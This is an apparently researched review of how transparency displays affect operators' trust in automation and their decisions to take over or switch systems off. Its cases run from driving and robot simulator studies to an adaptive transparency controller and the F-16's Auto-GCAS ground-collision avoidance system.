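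Information about a system's limits can also prompt an operator to switch it off. If a display shows that low sun has blinded the car's camera, the driver has good reason to take over.

Suppose a car makes 100 unusual manoeuvres, of which 80 are safe and 20 are not. Without a display, the driver takes over in 20% of the safe ones, because they look alarming, and in 40% of the unsafe ones. That makes 24 takeovers, of which 8 are justified. With a good display, the driver takes over in 5% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. That makes 22 takeovers, of which 18 are justified.

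The total has hardly changed, although the driver has become much better at choosing when to take over. If 40 of the 100 manoeuvres were unsafe, the same display would increase disengagements from 28 to 39. At these rates, the display reduces the total only if fewer than about 23% of manoeuvres are unsafe. The number of disengagements is therefore weak evidence of whether a display works, unless someone also checks which of them were justified.

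### A robot that leaves the planned route

Kox and colleagues tested whether an explanation protects trust when a robot does something unexpected. Eighty-two people, mostly university students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the mission, it turned off the planned route because the riverbed had dried up, which the participants could not yet see. The robot gave half of them regular spoken updates, including one that explained the faster route, and was silent for the other half.

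Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. Ratings held steady among those who heard the explanation and fell among those who did not, leaving a gap of 1.2 points just after the turn. The updates did not increase workload, as measured by a questionnaire and by how well participants counted barrels during the mission.

Hearing a voice does not seem to have raised trust by itself. In training, the robot also gave updates to half the participants, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of participants with a silent robot. Everyone had already watched a video of the planned route, so an announcement that the robot was approaching the bridge gave them no new information. Updates made a difference only when people could not have predicted the robot's behaviour without them, which supports the idea that information helps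 by making behaviour predictable.

The mission's outcome affected ratings at least as much as the explanation did. Half the participants learned at the end that the shortcut had saved two minutes, and the other half learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, while the gap between the versions with and without an explanation had shrunk to 0.8 points.

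In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was wrong because the riverbed was not fully dry. Kox and colleagues still found no sign that the explanation protected trust any less in those missions, though with about 20 people in each combination they could have missed a modest difference. A mistaken explanation can apparently still make a robot seem more trustworthy. If operators had been able to take over, the explanation might have dissuaded some of them from doing so when they should have.

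The participants had to follow the robot closely wherever it went, so the experiment shows how their opinion of it changed but not whether they would have switched it off.

### Knowing about a fault in advance

Jieun Lee summarised simulator experiments in which drivers' trust dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. The experiments also tested the effect of warning drivers beforehand. In the second experiment, 47 people played a game on a tablet while their car drove itself along a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, signalled the problem and stopped safely at the side of the road.

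Some drivers had learned before setting off that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger this safe stop. They had also experienced one on a practice drive. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust among the uninformed drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction and then returned to 5.55. Among the informed drivers, average trust changed little, from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83.

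Learning about the weakness did not measurably reduce drivers' trust at the start of the drive, which is encouraging for designers who worry that disclosing weaknesses will put people off. However, only 11 uninformed and 12 informed drivers experienced the malfunction. The dip in trust was statistically significant only in the uninformed group, which is weaker evidence that the groups differed than a direct test of the difference would be.

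The informed drivers had both heard the reason and practised the stop, so either could have protected their trust. In the first experiment, all 31 drivers had practised a malfunction without hearing the reason for it. Trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 among those who had another malfunction on the main drive, which suggests that practice alone was not enough. Reading about possible causes had no significant effect on trust in Jieun Lee's own study, so perhaps people need both the explanation and the practice.

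People may absorb little of the information available to them. The drivers who had experienced the malfunction answered three questions about how much they had expected it. The informed group averaged 3.82 out of 7 and the uninformed group 2.39. The information clearly made a difference, but even drivers who had heard the explanation and practised the stop did not, on average, strongly expect the malfunction.

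The drivers could take over at any time, but the results concern their trust ratings. When the car malfunctioned, it also stopped itself, so the system started the shutdown and the driver had little to decide.

### Explanations before and after an action

An explanation can influence the decision to take over only if it arrives in time. Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people, who each took four simulated drives of six to eight minutes. On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained each action within a second after taking it. On the fourth, it explained what it planned to do and asked for the driver's approval.

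Trust ratings were significantly higher with an early explanation than with a late one, no explanation, or a request for approval. When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings from the drives with early and late explanations, trust was no higher than on the drive with none. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

Participants did not trust the car more when they could veto its actions than when it explained them in advance. They rated the car that asked for approval as less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put it about level with the car that explained itself in advance. Their idea of trust may have included having a say, which the questionnaire did not cover.

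The study used different events for each kind of explanation, which weakens the comparison. The car slowed down, stopped or changed its route on the drive with early explanations, but it changed lanes in two of the three events on the drive with late ones. If a sudden lane change is more alarming than braking, some of the difference in trust may come from the manoeuvres. A stronger design would have used the same events with each kind of explanation, spread across different drivers.

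Nobody took over during the experiment, because participants were told to leave the car in control. A warning seven seconds ahead would probably also prevent some takeovers, since people would know that the braking was deliberate. But it would give a driver who disagreed with the plan seven seconds to take over before the car carried it out.

### Explaining the method and showing confidence

Pharmer and colleagues compared two kinds of transparency in a simulated ship, where students had to avoid a collision with another vessel. An automated aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The task's navigation rules favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes safer. Students who knew the rules might therefore reject good advice that seemed to break them.

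In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the rule into account, along with safety and efficiency. They followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment whose aid ignored the rule. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%. A good explanation should have both effects.

These figures are hard to compare because the aid's method had changed as well as the instructions, and the two groups of students took part in separate experiments. The article's introduction also puts compliance with left turns in the earlier experiment at 63%, which would mean no improvement. The two figures may be based on different trials, but the article does not explain the discrepancy. It is also inconsistent about whether the ships passed each other at a safer distance.

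The second experiment tested information about uncertainty, which belongs to the third level of Chen's model. Half of the 56 students saw how confident the aid was in each piece of advice. They complied 75.3% of the time and the others 72.2%, a difference well within chance. Average trust was 7.24 out of 10 among those who saw the aid's confidence and 8.10 among those who did not, which was also not a significant difference. When the aid was wrong, students who could see its confidence followed it slightly more often than the others, though this too could be chance.

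The confidence figures on the display may have been too similar to be useful. The aid showed 65% to 69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41% of the time, and 75% to 80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. A student could easily miss the difference between 68% and 76%, even though that difference separated unreliable advice from perfect advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this display than against showing uncertainty in general.

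Compliance fell in both groups as the problems got harder, from about 81% on the easiest to 64% on the hardest. The students apparently noticed for themselves where the aid was weak, so the confidence figure may have added little to what they could already see.

Trust and compliance correlated at 0.59 among students who saw the confidence figure and 0.67 among those who did not. Both correlations are higher than the 0.45 in the first experiment and far higher than Patton's average, but trust still accounted for less than half of the variation in compliance. Compliance is also not the same as leaving a system in control.

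### A controller that adjusts transparency

If the best amount of information depends on the operator's state, a machine could adjust its display as that state changes. Akash, McMahon and colleagues built and tested a controller that does this (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020).

On each mission, the participants searched 15 buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost a further 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, it reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

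The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the state of the world is partly hidden. The hidden states here are the person's trust and workload, each either low or high. The controller estimates them from whether the person accepts the recommendation and how long they take to respond. The model also includes what the robot has recommended and whether its previous recommendation was right. The controller can't change either of these, but it can choose the level of transparency.

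Akash and colleagues estimated the model from 196 people who had each completed three missions, one at each level of transparency. In the fitted model, a person with high trust accepts the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time. Suppose the controller puts the probability of high trust at 0.8 before a response, and the person then rejects the advice. The probability becomes

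0.8 × 0.021 ÷ (0.8 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.997) = 0.08

A single rejection is thus enough for the controller to classify trust as low. "Trust" in this model means little more than agreeing with the robot, and nobody asked the participants whether they trusted it. Someone who rejects the advice because a thermal image clearly shows a gunman would count as having low trust, even if their general opinion of the robot had not changed.

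The controller chooses the transparency that should give the best long-run reward, which is

R = ζ × R₁ + (1 − ζ) × R₂

R₁ is the expected search time, including any injury, and R₂ is the expected time to respond. Both count as negative, so shorter times are better. The weight ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. A second of searching counts the same as a second of deciding when ζ is 0.5, and 19 times as much when ζ is 0.95.

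With this reward, more trust is not always better. Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was a 30% chance of meeting them. A person who accepted that advice would lose 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while one who rejected it and wore heavy armour would lose 7. A person with no other information should therefore reject the robot's advice to wear light armour, even though that advice is right 70% of the time. When the robot recommended heavy armour, a person would lose 7 seconds by accepting and an average of 17 by rejecting.

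High transparency helped people disagree with the robot when they should. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous experience, it was the level most likely to move people from high to low trust. Akash and colleagues attribute this to people being able to inspect the images, make better-informed decisions and avoid following a faulty recommendation. But studying the images took time, and with ζ at 0.5, the controller never used high transparency. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it used high transparency when a person's trust was very likely to be high, to stop them from accepting advice too readily.

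Akash and colleagues tested the controller in two further online experiments, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions. Among the fixed displays, people made the best decisions with high transparency and responded faster with low and medium. The adaptive versions fell between the high and low displays on both measures, so the controller let a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy but did not beat the best fixed display on either. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with a fixed medium display but took longer.

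A controller like this for an autopilot would have the same problem as Xu's trust model for drone supervisors, because pilots intervene too rarely to provide much data. A better display may come too late once the pilot has switched the autopilot off, so the controller would need earlier signs of falling trust, such as where the pilot is looking.

Researchers have since applied similar models to driving. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) cites a model of trust and workload for cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It also describes its own model, which takes trust into account when planning the car's actions instead of adjusting what the car displays. People in a simulator reported their trust by pressing buttons on the steering wheel, so the researchers did not have to infer it from agreement.

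Jeevanandam and Jain's model of when drivers take over came closer to voluntary disengagement, but it does not determine what to display. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) continues the work on estimating drivers' mental states in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. Combining such estimates with an adjustable display would make it possible to test more directly whether transparency affects disengagement.

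### Whether more transparency means fewer disengagements

Explaining a surprising but safe action in advance probably prevents some unnecessary disengagements. Kox and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback delayed or prevented unnecessary manual intervention. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency made people depend more on automation. But dependence in such research often means following advice, and an average across studies doesn't show whether people depended on the automation at the right times.

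The results from the armour task count against the broader claim. More information often made people less willing to follow the robot, and their decisions improved. If the same holds for a car or an autopilot, operators could switch off a more transparent system more often because they understand it better.

Few of these experiments could have tested either claim directly, because of what they measured.

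| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Could people take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator study of malfunctions | Information and practice beforehand | Trust ratings | Yes, but the results concern ratings |
| Du and colleagues | Timing of explanations | Trust ratings and rankings | No, by instruction |
| Kox and colleagues | Updates or silence | Ratings of trustworthiness | No |
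| Pharmer and colleagues | Information about method and confidence | Compliance and trust ratings | They could reject advice |
| Akash and colleagues | Amount of information | Compliance and response time | They could reject advice |

A master's thesis by Avgousti, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (2025), counted how often passengers intervened. Thirty-six people rode in a driverless car in virtual reality and could press one button to make it more cautious and another to override it. On the final drive, the car explained its actions by voice to half of them and by text to the other half. People who heard the explanations pressed the buttons about one more time on average than those who read them and rated their trust 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, but neither difference was significant.

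Avgousti counted button presses only on the final drive, when everyone received explanations, so the thesis can't show whether explaining reduces interventions. The presses were also milder than a disengagement, since the car returned to its normal behaviour after seven seconds. Either button could make a stopped or stopping car move on, so some participants may have pressed out of impatience with a cautious car rather than doubt about its safety.

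A better experiment would let people switch the system off, and would separately vary whether the display explains the next action and whether that action is safe. If transparency works as it should, the explanation would reduce disengagements before safe actions and increase them before unsafe ones. The experiment would also ask people how well they felt they could see what the system was doing, to check whether the display had changed perceived transparency.

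Until someone runs such an experiment, a change in disengagements after a new display is introduced is hard to interpret. Suppose an airline starts showing pilots the autopilot's confidence level, and disengagements rise by a third. The pilots may have lost trust in the autopilot, or they may now be taking over in the few situations where it was always weak. Selective takeover is the more likely explanation if the extra disengagements occur mainly when the displayed confidence is low and pilots switch the autopilot back on once it recovers.

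## A system pilots may switch off: automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Few experiments on transparency let people switch the system off, but pilots of the US Air Force's F-16 fighter can switch off its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Auto-GCAS takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Pilots can see the manoeuvre coming on a display and recognise it from their training. If predictability and transparency make people less likely to reject a system, they should make pilots less likely to switch Auto-GCAS off.

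Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give two common causes: the pilot loses track of which way the aircraft is pointing, or passes out under the forces of a hard manoeuvre.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the path leads into the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual.

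The pilot is already flying the aircraft when Auto-GCAS is on, and the system can take over only briefly in an emergency. Switching it off therefore creates no extra work, unlike switching off an autopilot, and most pilots who do so will never face an emergency in which they need it.

Comparing trust with self-confidence also works badly here. A pilot may feel sure of avoiding the ground by hand, but can't do so while unconscious. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, report that several test pilots expected the system to help their colleagues but thought they were too good to need it themselves. Such a pilot could switch it off while believing that it works perfectly.

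### Why avoiding crashes came third

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that endangers them or gets in the way of the mission, and it can't protect them while it is off.

Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes, but interferes so often that 30% of pilots switch it off. It would actually prevent 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69%. A more restrained version that could prevent only 90%, but that just 2% of pilots switch off, would prevent about 88%. (This assumes that the pilots who switch it off are as likely to crash as the others.)

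Pilots would also experience far more needless pull-ups than necessary ones, because real emergencies are so rare. If a crash threatened once in 50,000 flights and the system pulled up needlessly once in 1,000, there would be 50 needless pull-ups for every real emergency. Most pilots would know the system only as a nuisance, even if it prevented nearly every crash.

Niedober and colleagues say that nuisance warnings had already led pilots to turn off earlier terrain warning systems, which sound an alarm and leave the pilot to respond. Flying's *Don’t Mute Aural TAWS Alerts, FAA Warns Pilots* reports that the US aviation regulator identified pilots' silencing of terrain alarms as a factor in fatal accidents. Some of these pilots may have trusted the alarms to detect terrain, but silenced them because they already knew the terrain was there.

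### The nuisance budget

To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

The engineers compared the start of each pull-up with the last moment at which the aircraft could have cleared the ground by pulling up as hard as possible. They found that an automatic pull-up feels premature and annoys the pilot if it begins more than about 1.5 seconds before that moment.

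The engineers called this period the nuisance budget because they could use it to allow for errors. The terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the calculated path of the pull-up are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to act a little early to be safe. If the errors had required a margin of two seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between a system that annoyed pilots and one that sometimes let the aircraft hit the ground.

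Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a steep dive needs far more room than a shallow one. For example, if an aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second towards flat ground in a 5-degree dive, and a 5-G pull-up takes effect at once, the aircraft descends about 26 metres in 1.5 seconds and another 4 during the pull-up. An automatic pull-up would therefore feel premature if it began above about 30 metres. In a 45-degree dive, the aircraft descends about 210 metres in the same time and another 290 during the pull-up, so the limit is about 500 metres.

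A system that always acted at 500 metres would constantly interrupt low flying, and one that always acted at 30 metres would be much too late in the steep dive. The limit of 1.5 seconds works for both. It should also suit other aircraft, because the engineers count it back from the last moment when each aircraft could still recover. A less agile aircraft has to start its pull-up sooner, but its pilot's tolerance for an early pull-up is about the same.

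The time budget also explains why a better alarm would not have solved the problem. Earlier research found that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. An alarm therefore has to sound at least two seconds before the last moment, half a second earlier than the pilot would find reasonable. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance alarms, and that the recovery itself has to be automatic.

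### What raised and lowered the test pilots' trust

Two papers, one by Koltai and colleagues and one by Lyons and colleagues, report on the same 15 test pilots, who had a median of 2.5 years' experience with Auto-GCAS. The pilots answered an online survey and then gave interviews. They cared most that the system avoided false activations, and they said it didn't pull up sooner than they would have.

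They had also seen it perform reliably in tests, and its wings-level pull-up matched their own training. This familiarity probably helps prevent the kind of surprise that Ribbit's pilots felt when their aircraft safely dipped its nose.

Some influences on trust had little to do with how the system behaved. Pilots said that their good opinion of the engineers and managers made them trust Auto-GCAS more before they had flown with it. Rumours reduced trust. After one crash, people said that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although the aircraft wasn't fitted with it. Some pilots also mistook a different system they had flown with for Auto-GCAS. A pilot might therefore switch off Auto-GCAS because of another system's faults.

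Eleven of the pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, where a diagonal line represented trust that matched the system's capability. They tended to start below the line and finish just under it, which Koltai and colleagues interpret as healthy scepticism. But the pilots marked both points from memory. They also judged the system's capability themselves, so a pilot who greatly overestimated it could still have ended up on the line.

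Niedober and colleagues asked engineers to predict where pilots would place themselves on the same graph. One engineer marked two points, one for pilots' trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for their trust that it would not interfere with the mission. These two kinds of trust could easily differ, and the second probably matters more when pilots decide whether to switch the system off.

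The interviews can't show how much each feature contributed, because the pilots had experienced the low rate of false activations, the familiar manoeuvre and the display together. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people involved in developing and testing Auto-GCAS may have viewed it too favourably. Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-wrote both articles about the test pilots, had worked on digital terrain maps for such systems.

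### Chevrons and flying lower

Two chevrons, or arrowheads, on the pilot's head-up display make Auto-GCAS transparent. They appear on the left and right when the system detects a possible collision, and move towards each other as the danger grows. When they meet, the pull-up begins.

Test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, and some liked having the chance to pull up before it did. Pilots who pull up first will experience fewer automatic pull-ups, which could make the system seem less intrusive. They make the recovery themselves while leaving the system on, and they may not doubt that it would have worked.

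The same chevrons can show pilots how much lower they can fly. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Koltai and colleagues worry that pilots in combat units will use it to fly more aggressively. The danger here is that pilots leave the system on and trust it too much.

Auto-GCAS can still reduce crashes even if it makes pilots a little bolder. If it prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to crash as often as they would without it. However, 98% is the designers' highest estimate of the share of past accidents it would have prevented, and the pilots in those accidents had no chevrons showing them how close they could go. The 1.5 seconds also partly allow for errors in the map and the aircraft's position, so a pilot who treats the chevrons as an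 exact measure of safety may have less time than they think.

Pilots who flew lower would trigger more automatic pull-ups. They might come to see these as interference, even though their own flying had caused them, and eventually switch the system off. Someone who knew only that they had switched it off would probably conclude that they had never trusted it enough, although they had at first trusted it too much. No test pilot is reported to have gone through this sequence, but it would be worth looking for.

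Pilots who tested systems during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested whether systems were ready for service wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest that pilots in ordinary units may not need the chevrons if test pilots have already used them to calibrate their own trust. This is hard to accept, because a new pilot doesn't gain a test pilot's experience just by flying the same aircraft.

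Some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash, and combat systems often had priority for funding over safety systems. Supporters of Auto-GCAS therefore presented it to decision makers and pilots as an improvement in both combat and safety. This may have made misuse more likely, because a pilot who has heard that a system improves combat performance has some reason to fly differently with it.

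Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that would compare pilots' trust, perceived risk and changes in altitude with and without the chevrons. This would be a good test of whether the chevrons encourage pilots to fly lower. If the pilots could also switch the system off, the same experiment could show whether transparency makes them more willing to leave it on.

### Pilots in ordinary units

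The Air Force began using Auto-GCAS in routine F-16 operations in 2014. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016) reports an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. Their trust was related to their own characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation, much as in earlier research on automation. Only about 12% of them had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system by its reputation, their training and the absence of needless pull-ups.

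Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed survey data from 142 operational F-16 pilots, collected shortly after Auto-GCAS entered service. The technology acceptance model relates how useful and easy to use people find a technology to how they use it. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, a later article based on the same survey, found that pilots who found Auto-GCAS easier to use also tended to find it more useful, though the relation was only moderate. Both publications appear to describe the same pilots, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

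Researchers also planned to follow operational pilots for four years, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year, in which the researchers interviewed F-16 pilots. Interviews are a good way to find out why a pilot distrusts a system, but they don't reliably measure how often pilots switch it off.

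None of these studies appears to report such a count, or a breakdown of pilots' reasons for switching Auto-GCAS off. Richardson's model includes "usage behavior", but the data come from a survey, not a record of the switch. The case therefore provides fairly good evidence about what makes pilots say they trust a system, but no direct evidence that pilots with less trust switch it off more often, or that the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre lead them to leave it on.

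Auto-GCAS has saved at least one pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16, a trainee from an allied country whom Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The system must already have been on, since an unconscious pilot can't engage it. But the fact that it was on doesn't show how much the trainee trusted it, because a pilot who has never thought about the switch will also leave it on.

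To learn how switching Auto-GCAS off relates to trust, the Air Force would need to record when pilots turn it off and back on, how low they were flying, whether the chevrons were showing and whether the system had just pulled the aircraft up. Someone would also need to ask the pilots why they switched it off. Because so few pilots had experienced an activation at the time of the survey, the questions should cover what they had heard about the system as well as what it had done in their own aircraft.
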